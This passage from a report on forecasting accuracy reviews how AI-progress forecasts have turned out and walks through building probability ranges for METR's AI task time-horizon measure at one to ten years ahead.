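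Rethink Priorities also tried the same-question comparison on statistical forecasts of the results of eight development trials. One forecast might use two years of data to predict a deworming programme's effect on income in year ten, and another might use six years of data to predict the same result. The variance of the errors rose gradually and roughly in a straight line with the horizon, which is broadly what the square-root rule implies. But only one of the trials lasted twenty years, and statistical forecasts are weak evidence about human judgement.

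### Too many "yes" answers

On both websites, forecasters overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", and Rethink Priorities found that the error seemed to grow with the horizon. Its researchers fitted a correction to part of the PredictionBook data that lowers an 80% forecast to about 74% for outcomes less than a year away and 58% for outcomes more than five years away. The formula shouldn't be used directly, because it turns a 10% forecast at the longest horizon into a negative number, and only about 3% of the forecasts were for outcomes more than five years away.

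Most questions on these sites name a specific new event. People may find it hard to give a low probability to an event that sounds plausible and has many years to happen, even if such events are rare. But the bias isn't universal. In Tetlock's data, 25-year forecasts were on average six percentage points too high for proliferation and three points too low for border changes. Some of that shortfall may come from the instruction to round small probabilities down to zero. So a planner should check a long-range forecast that something will happen against the base rate, but shouldn't mark down every such forecast by a fixed amount.

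### Is long-range forecasting hopeless?

In 2015 Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Tetlock and colleagues now distinguish between sceptics and "meliorists". Sceptics hold that small accidents change the course of history, so any successful long-range forecast is luck. Meliorists expect some questions, but not others, to stay predictable for decades.

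The newer results contradict the sceptics' general claim. At ten years, forecasters on both topics beat a base rate that they could only have known in hindsight. The proliferation experts also beat the non-experts when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the hard cases, so their lead didn't come only from easy cases such as ruling out Sweden and Brazil as nuclear powers. This held whether the hard cases were just the countries that tested weapons or also included Iran and other states under suspicion. The experts also kept their lead when the outcomes were recoded as if Iran had built a bomb.

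The sceptics' stronger objection is that the success with proliferation covers only one topic in one period. Expertise made no difference on the border questions, and the forecasts of economic growth lost most of their value within two years. None of this is evidence that the proliferation result would hold for a fast-changing subject such as AI.

Their case is strongest for rare catastrophes. In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25. Non-experts said 13% and 18%. None was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73 (lower is better).

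The peaceful outcome is also weak evidence about the real risk. The chance of 25 years without nuclear war is 78% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 98% if it is 0.1%, so one such period favours the lower figure by only about 1.25 to 1. At longer horizons the two groups barely disagreed, with experts putting the risk within a century at 40% and non-experts at 42%.

For more ordinary questions, accuracy on short-range forecasts may help predict accuracy on long-range ones. In Tetlock's data, accuracy fell more slowly on the topic where experts already had an edge at shorter horizons. That pattern comes from only two topics, but planners can check for a short-range edge long before a 25-year forecast comes due. If specialists can't beat well-informed outsiders on five-year questions in a field, planners have little reason to accept 25-year forecasts from them that are far from the base rate.

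## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Almost none of the long-range forecasts about AI have reached their target dates. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023 only 69 had an unambiguous answer (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Most AI forecasts that can be checked cover one to three years and concern company revenue, a few famous milestones, and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems.

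### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 172 questions covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results in AI.

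| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Suppose these percentages are the chances that each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. A group whose distributions had the right centre and width would then average about 50%, because good and bad surprises would balance. The experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

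All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. One surprise isn't enough to tell whether the forecasters should have expected more progress or just allowed for a wider range of outcomes.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the two groups' median forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high.

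The results are little help in deciding whose views of the distant future to trust. Across all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, so they disagree with the others mainly about dates too distant for forecasts to be scored yet. Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

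### Forecasts one year ahead

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares several measures of AI progress at the end of 2025 with the median forecasts that 421 people made around the end of 2024. Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group already believed in fast progress.

| | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
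|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
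| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Across the five, the actual gain was between 0.56 and 1.74 times the forecast gain. That is good accuracy, but it comes from a single year and the median of a large group. Some individual answers were careless, such as predictions of RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest score possible.

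Revenue was the biggest miss. The survey's starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. In proportional terms, the outdated figure accounts for roughly half of the miss, and faster growth than expected accounts for the rest.

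The group also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise the risk ratings for its models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings rose, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category within months.

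Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025. That spring, Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) opened for forecasts of the best score by the end of the year. With 14 forecasters, the median was 64.6%, and the middle half of the distribution was 50.6% to 75.1%. With 24 forecasters, the estimate was 55.4%. The top score was still only 38.3% on 2 February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). Both forecasts were much too high, and the outcome was well below the middle half of the distribution.

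The following year's forecast erred, if anything, in the other direction. Octagon's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026* shows a prediction market giving a 56% chance of at least 60% and a 21% chance of at least 75%, which implies a median of about 62%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which is above the market's median but well within its range. The comparison is rough because the model could use tools, which the market's rules may not allow. The market also appears to have been thinly traded, because its prices were inconsistent. It gave no chance to a score of 70% or more, despite the 21% chance it gave to at least 75%.

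The annual State of AI Report (2026) has the longest run of one-year forecasts, with 69 of its own predictions graded since 2018. The predictions did not include probabilities, and the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Many of the misses predicted the right development too early. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022. Predictions about companies' products and behaviour scored 75%, counting partial hits as half, compared with 38% each for investment and geopolitics, though those two categories had only four predictions each.

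### Milestones that came early

In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* appeared.

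The jump was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader commented on the post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had solved three between them. Some forecasters also did better than the panel's median, since the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. Something similar happened in spring 2026, when the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

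The most striking case is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. On 20 November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

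Many of the doubtful panellists had argued from a base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. A constant rate of 4% a year gives a 9% chance of another solution by the end of 2027 and just under 20% by the end of 2030, which almost exactly match the median answers. The match may be a coincidence, but the argument failed because its base rate came from a period before AI could do this kind of work.

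Company forecasts are sometimes close on timing. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and would do so within 12 to 18 months. A rival did so after about 20 months. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had said AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

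### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that a small group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate programming and then AI research during 2027, which leads to superintelligence. The title refers to the year that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered most likely, though many readers took it as a point forecast. His median had already moved to 2028 by publication, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained. A distribution with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year.

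Newspapers later compared the old most likely year with new medians, or with the output of the group's computer model, and overstated the delay. In response, the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which gives a history of the medians of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. These medians are for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, although some early entries were reconstructed from forecasts of slightly different events. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

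| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in total. Under the revision test, such a run is a warning sign of bias, although the test strictly applies to averages, not medians. Since then both men have moved their dates later and then earlier again, so their recent revisions give no clear sign of bias. Lifland's median moved by about four years in nine months and then by a year and a half in three months, which suggests that the exact year in such a forecast means little.

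In early 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By August 2026, the group had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90% of the scenario's.

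The group's early-2026 figure would have been about 75% instead of about 65% if it had averaged the individual predictions without first grouping them by category. But any steady error in pace, like a mistaken trend, makes the error in the date grow in proportion to the horizon. At 65% of the expected pace, an event forecast for one year ahead happens about six months late, and one forecast for three years ahead happens about 19 months late.

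The scenario's forecasts were less accurate about governments than about technology. It predicted that China would consolidate its AI companies' projects by mid-2026, which the group says has not happened. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026), one person's grading of eight of the essay's major predictions, rates three as on track, four as unresolved and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

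### Why rewording a question can move the answer by years

The RAND review noted that rewording a question can shift a survey's median date by 10 to 15 years. The median in the large survey of AI researchers moved by about that much between two rounds, so a change of wording could have produced an equally large shift even if no one's beliefs had changed.

This is partly due to the same arithmetic as for the pension depletion date. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, so if that probability rises slowly, a small change in it moves the median a long way.

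Assuming AGI arrives this century, the expert panel's 2026 forecast puts a quarter of the probability between 2039 and 2050 and another quarter between 2050 and 2065, or about 1.7 percentage points a year after 2050. If a question's wording made experts ten points more doubtful, their median would therefore move about six years later. The median is even more sensitive when the distribution is flatter. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which Lifland converts to a median of about 2070. By early 2020 the probability had risen to 40% and the median had moved to about 2050, so a ten-point change corresponded to a twenty-year shift in the median.

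Ten points is not a large change. People favor round numbers and tend to anchor on a date or percentage in the question. Asking for the probability of AGI by 2040 may produce a different distribution from asking for the year by which AGI is 50% likely, even though the two answers should agree.

Forecasters sometimes answer a different question from the one in the headline. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. It then reported the average answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. A critic objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), and the Institute corrected its report and the post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*.

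The difference matters because two people can both answer 25% and mean different things. One may be certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", which rules out a majority, while the other may think there is a 25% chance that everyone will choose it.

Resolution rules can have a similar effect. The Millennium Prize requires at least two years between publication and award, and many panellists gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 partly for that reason. Some of them may have expected AI to solve a problem much sooner than their answers suggest. A forecast's conditions can also change between editions. For its August 2026 dates, the AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. It had not made clear whether its earlier dates assumed this.

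### Too slow, too narrow, or both

The table lists forecasts by horizon. "Too slow" means that the outcome was higher or came sooner than forecast, or that forecasters had given it a low probability.

| Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | Humanity's Last Exam before 2026: 64.6% | At most 38.3% | Too fast |
| | SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025: 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
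| | OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025: $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| 1–3 years | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025: $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| | Public concern about technology, end of 2025: 2% | 0.625% | Too fast |
| | Mathematics-olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% or 8.6% chance | July 2025 | Too slow |
| | AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2027: 10% chance | September 2026 | Too slow |
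| 3–10 years | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2030: 33% | 33% by early 2026 | Too slow |
| Over 10 years | AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2040: 60% chance | September 2026 | Sooner than most expected |
| | Human-level AI: median of 2060, given in 2021 | Not yet due | Unknown; since revised to about 2033 |

Both long-range forecasts with an outcome underestimated progress, but this partly reflects how early they were checked. If a benchmark score passes its 2030 forecast in 2026, the forecast is already known to be too low, whereas a forecast that was too high can't be marked wrong until 2030. The first long-range forecasts to be resolved will therefore mostly be those that underestimated progress, even if as many turn out to have overestimated it.

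Forecasts whose target dates have passed are fairer evidence, and they have been wrong in both directions. The experts and superforecasters of 2022 underestimated AI progress, while the people who forecast results on Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 overestimated it, as *AI 2027* has so far. A planner who moved every AI forecast earlier by a fixed amount would have made the 2022 forecasts more accurate and the others less accurate.

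The case that ranges are too narrow is somewhat stronger, because misses in either direction support it. The superforecasters assigned an average probability of only 9.7% to what happened, and the result for Humanity's Last Exam fell outside the Metaculus range in the opposite direction. Still, few AI forecasters have published ranges that can be scored, and most of the evidence comes from a few large surprises.

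Economic forecasts need wide ranges even at one year. Forecasters who did well at predicting benchmarks over one year underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. The expert panel seems to allow for this uncertainty on one economic measure. Its median expert expected the value of top AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, but gave a 25% chance that it would reach $21 million as early as 2026.

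Forecasters can correct one cause of the slow forecasts. On Cybench, Epoch AI found that some forecasters reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the benchmark's existing trend. Across all subjects in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and there was no sign that the group's median beat it either. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities. A trend is a sensible starting point for the central estimate, but it can fail near a benchmark's ceiling. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected the rapid gains to continue to nearly 90%, but the best score stopped at 81%.

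## Working out a range for an AI forecast

Few AI forecasts have passed their target dates, so a planner has to build a range from a mix of measurements and judgments. The best-documented data series to try this on comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The term does not refer to how far ahead a forecast looks.

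### What METR measures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that took from a second to 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

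chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that models reached 80% reliability only on tasks four to six times shorter than their time horizons. If that still holds, a model with a time horizon of 27 hours completes about 80% of five-hour tasks.

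METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, and that models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The people METR timed knew little about each project beforehand, much like new hires. On some of METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so the time horizon depends heavily on who is timed.

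Most of the tasks also have answers that a program can check. In METR's latest tests, models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast of the time horizon is therefore about well-specified technical work.

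METR currently estimates that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Checking the old trend first

Before extending a trend, a planner can check how accurate the previous one was. In March 2025 the longest AI time horizon was about one hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached 2^(20/7) hours, or about 7 hours, twenty months later. The measured figure was 27 hours, nearly four times as high. The trend would have taken 33 months to reach 27 hours, so that level came 13 months early.

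The published error range would not have helped much. Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, which implies 6 to 13 hours by November 2026. That interval covered only the random variation from the choice of tasks and test runs. They warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work. Their estimate from 2024 models alone was a better guide. It suggested a doubling time of 143 days, which implies 19 hours for the same date, but they had little confidence in it because it rested on so few models.

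Part of the miss may come from METR changing its tasks in between, since the choice of tasks can greatly affect the estimate. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 12 hours, while *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to different machine-learning tasks, puts it at about 38 hours. That is a factor of three, almost as large as the miss, which was a factor of four.

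A second forecast, made in January 2026 by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, did better. It put the longest time horizon at the end of the year at a median of 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40. Cotra had started from the long-run trend and moved the median up in case the recent, faster pace continued. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. That single measurement was a poor reason to abandon the forecast, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27 hours is close to the original median, though the tasks are new and the year is not quite over.

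### From two growth rates to a range

A planner at the end of 2026 can defend a doubling time of either 3.6 months, the recent figure, or seven months, which fitted the years from 2019 to early 2025.

| Growth from today's level | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 100,000-fold | 11 billion-fold |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3-fold | 35-fold | 380-fold | 145,000-fold |
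| Ratio between the two | 3 | 29 | 270 | 75,000 |

With a starting point of 27 hours, the two rates give a range of about 90 to 270 hours after one year. After three years, the range is from about 950 hours (about six months of full-time work) to about 28,000 hours (14 years).

As with the pension depletion date, a forecast of when AI will reach a given level can be much steadier than a forecast of its level on a given date. Kwa and colleagues use 167 hours as a month of work. The fast trend reaches that in September 2027 and the slow one around June 2028. Both dates are at or before the start of the 2025 paper's 80% range, which ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. If the true starting level were 13.5 hours instead of 27, each date would be one doubling time later, which is 3.6 months for the fast trend and 7 months for the slow one.

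**Measurement error** affects the level more than the growth rate. METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone can move a model's time horizon by a factor of two in either direction. It also found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent figures by up to 35%, and that noise in the estimated task lengths could mean the true values are up to 60% lower. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the figures by 28 to 47%. Because these corrections go in both directions, it is reasonable to leave the central estimate at 27 hours and treat the factor of two as a 95% range, which is a standard error of 0.35 in natural logarithms.

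A factor of two is a little narrow for the new figure, because it assumes that the new tasks have fixed the problems with the old set. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on the old set were unreliable, and in January 2026 it had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The growth rate looks firmer. ErnestScribbler's doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, and the WeirdML tasks gave 4.8 months despite their very different levels. Kwa and colleagues explain that an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score, which moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope much. But the choice of tasks can still affect the slope. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days when the set grew from 170 to 228 tasks.

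**Variation around the trend** can be estimated from the differences between years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. These equal yearly growth of 1.21, 1.37 and 1.87 in natural logarithms, with a standard deviation of 0.35. That standard deviation is rough, because three figures that rise in order look more like a changing trend than like random shocks.

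The remaining part is uncertainty about the trend itself. Suppose the planner treats 3.6 and 7 months as the ends of an 80% range. The corresponding growth rates are 2.31 and 1.19 a year. Their midpoint is 1.75, a doubling time of about 4.75 months, and the implied standard error is 0.44 a year. Trend error again grows in proportion to the horizon, so for a forecast h years ahead

error variance = 0.35² + 0.35²h + 0.44²h²

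One year ahead, the central estimate is 155 hours, with a standard error of 0.66 on the natural log scale. Dividing and multiplying the estimate by 2.3 gives an 80% range of 66 to 360 hours. Three years ahead, the 80% range is about 760 to 35,000 hours. Uncertainty about the doubling time contributes 44% of the variance at one year and 78% at three.

Applying the same method to the figures from March 2025, with a start of one hour and doubling times of 143 days and seven months, gives an 80% range of 5 to 28 hours for November 2026. That range barely includes the 27 hours. The test also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the estimate of yearly variation uses growth in 2025, which was not fully known that March.

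### What the past data leave out

The range so far depends on growth continuing somewhere near the rates already seen. Growth might depart from those rates for several reasons, and the time-horizon record provides little evidence about any of them.

**Compute, power and money.** According to Kwa and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and early 2025. They doubt that developers can repeat this increase many times over within five years, because chips, electricity or financing could run short. The researchers expect these limits to slow growth only somewhat, since better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware.

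The 2025 paper predicted that AI research would be substantially automated once time horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

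People who accept the estimate still disagree about what follows. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that such shortages always prevent acceleration, but it doesn't show whether they would prevent a tenfold one. A planner who adjusts the 3.6-month doubling time for the speed-up so far would also be counting it twice, because the doubling time already reflects it.

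Regulation could slow or halt AI development, and the data include no earlier case from which to estimate the effect. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that slowing AI development became front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026.

**Task length may stop being a good measure of difficulty.** Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should hold beyond about 30 hours, so a further tenfold rise might be a small step or an enormous one.

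Measurement also has a practical limit, because timing several people on a year-long task would take a year, and by then the models would be out of date. If a working year of 2,000 hours is the longest task that anyone will measure, the fast trend passes it in under two years and the slow one in about three and a half. Kwa and colleagues also point out that an AI that could do everything experts can do would have an infinite time horizon. The upper end of a long-range forecast should therefore be given as "off the scale" rather than as a number.

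### Giving the possibilities probabilities and mixing them

The planner can sort these possibilities into three branches. In the first, growth stays within the range already calculated. In the second, shortages or regulation slow growth to an average doubling time of 12 months. In the third, the doubling time averages 2.4 months, twice the central pace. For simplicity, each branch has the same spread around its own centre.

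The record is weak evidence of how often the trend breaks. Since 2019 there have arguably been two breaks, one around 2024 and one in late 2025, or about one every four years. A constant 25% yearly chance of a break leaves the first branch with a probability of 75% after one year, 42% after three, 24% after five and 6% after ten. The record doesn't show how to divide the remaining probability. Both past breaks were accelerations, but the physical and political limits are getting closer. If the planner splits the remainder evenly, the report should label that split as a judgement.

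To mix the branches, the planner weights each branch's probabilities. Take the chance that the time horizon exceeds 2,000 hours in three years' time. It is 74% if the trend holds, 7% in the slower branch and almost 100% in the faster one:

0.42 × 74% + 0.29 × 7% + 0.29 × 100% = 62%

The bottom of the mixed 80% range is the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below. To find it, the planner tries values until the weighted chances add up to 10%, rather than averaging the bottoms of the three ranges. One year ahead, that value is about 53 hours. The chance of a lower figure is 5% if the trend holds, 49% in the slower branch and practically zero in the faster one, and 0.75 × 5% + 0.125 × 49% is about 10%. The planner finds the top in the same way, and it is about 620 hours.

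Somewhere between one and two years ahead, the assumed branches, which rest on judgement, start to add more width to the range than everything estimated from past data. One year ahead, the top of the range from past data is 5.5 times the bottom, and mixing in the other branches roughly doubles that ratio to 12. Two years ahead, the ratio from past data is 15, and mixing in the other branches multiplies it by 23, to about 360. On the 25% assumption, the trend is more likely than not to have broken by about two and a half years ahead.

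Changing the even split between slowdown and acceleration affects decisions more at three years than at one. Suppose one planner thinks a slowdown is three times as likely as an acceleration, and another thinks the reverse. The first would put the chance that models can do month-long tasks one year from now at 41% and the second at 53%, which would rarely lead to different plans. For tasks that take a working year, three years from now, their answers would be 48% and 75%. More data on past time horizons would do little to settle that disagreement, but evidence about whether research speed-ups compound could settle it.

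### Borrowing error rates from energy and pensions

A planner could base the range on past errors from a field that has many of them. The argument for doing so is that the borrowed record includes surprises that nobody in AI has had time to experience. Experts in every field can explain why their subject is different, but their ranges have usually been too narrow. EIA's analysts understood coal, yet a planner using their first few ten-year errors would still have missed the shale boom.

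The sizes of EIA's errors do not carry over to AI, though. The seven-month trend missed by 1.3 in natural logarithms after 20 months. EIA's oil price forecasts are among its least accurate, but the standard deviation of their errors on the same scale is only 0.81 after ten years. A planner who applied the one-year oil error to the central estimate of 155 hours would get an 80% range of about 120 to 200 hours, which is much too narrow for a quantity that grows several-fold every year.

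Choosing a faster-moving field leads to the opposite problem. In Farmer and Lafond's data on technology costs, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Extending their line relating the two to the growth rate of AI task time horizons gives a typical yearly shock of about 1.3, nearly four times the 0.35 estimated from AI's own record. But that growth rate is more than three times the fastest rate quoted for the line, which describes falling costs rather than lengthening tasks. A one-year error borrowed from another field could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3, depending on which field the planner chooses.

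Across energy, technology costs and pensions, long-range errors came largely from mistaken trends and from changes in factors that the models held fixed. AI forecasters can reasonably borrow this pattern. It supports letting trend error grow in proportion to the forecast horizon, although AI's record is too short to show that it grows this way.

A planner can also borrow a correction for overconfidence. Revisions to the 2010 pension range suggested that it should have been 1.3 to 2.2 times as wide. Making the one-year AI range 1.5 times as wide on the logarithmic scale gives about 43 to 550 hours. That is close to the 53 to 620 hours from mixing the branches, which is mildly reassuring because the two methods have so little in common. At three years, however, the widened range starts at 290 hours and the mixed range at 115, because widening the range around a single trend still gives little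 weight to a lasting slowdown.

### Ranges at one, three, five and ten years

The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026. "Off the scale" means more than 2,000 hours, a working year.

| Forecast for | 80% range if the trend holds | 80% range with possible breaks | Chance of being off the scale | What the range rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead (late 2027) | 66–360 hours | 53–620 hours | 1% | Mostly METR's measurements and the recent trend |
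| 3 years ahead (late 2029) | 760–35,000 hours | 115 hours to off the scale | 62% | Mostly the chances given to a slowdown and an acceleration |
| 5 years ahead (late 2031) | 8,300–3.5 million hours | 190 hours to off the scale | 75% | Almost entirely those chances, and how severe a slowdown would be |
| 10 years ahead (late 2036) | 3 million–360 billion hours | 700 hours to off the scale | 87% | Judgement alone; the measure has probably lapsed |

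The top of the ten-year range in the second column is 180 million years of full-time work. No one could set a task that long, so the measure stops making sense before the calculation reaches that figure.

The percentages in the fourth column rise partly because time horizons keep doubling every year even in the slower branch, so the rise should not be read as growing confidence. If a slowdown instead meant that time horizons stopped growing before they reached 2,000 hours, the chance of being off the scale would fall only from 62% to 60% at three years, but from 87% to 53% at ten years.

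## When one probability distribution is not enough

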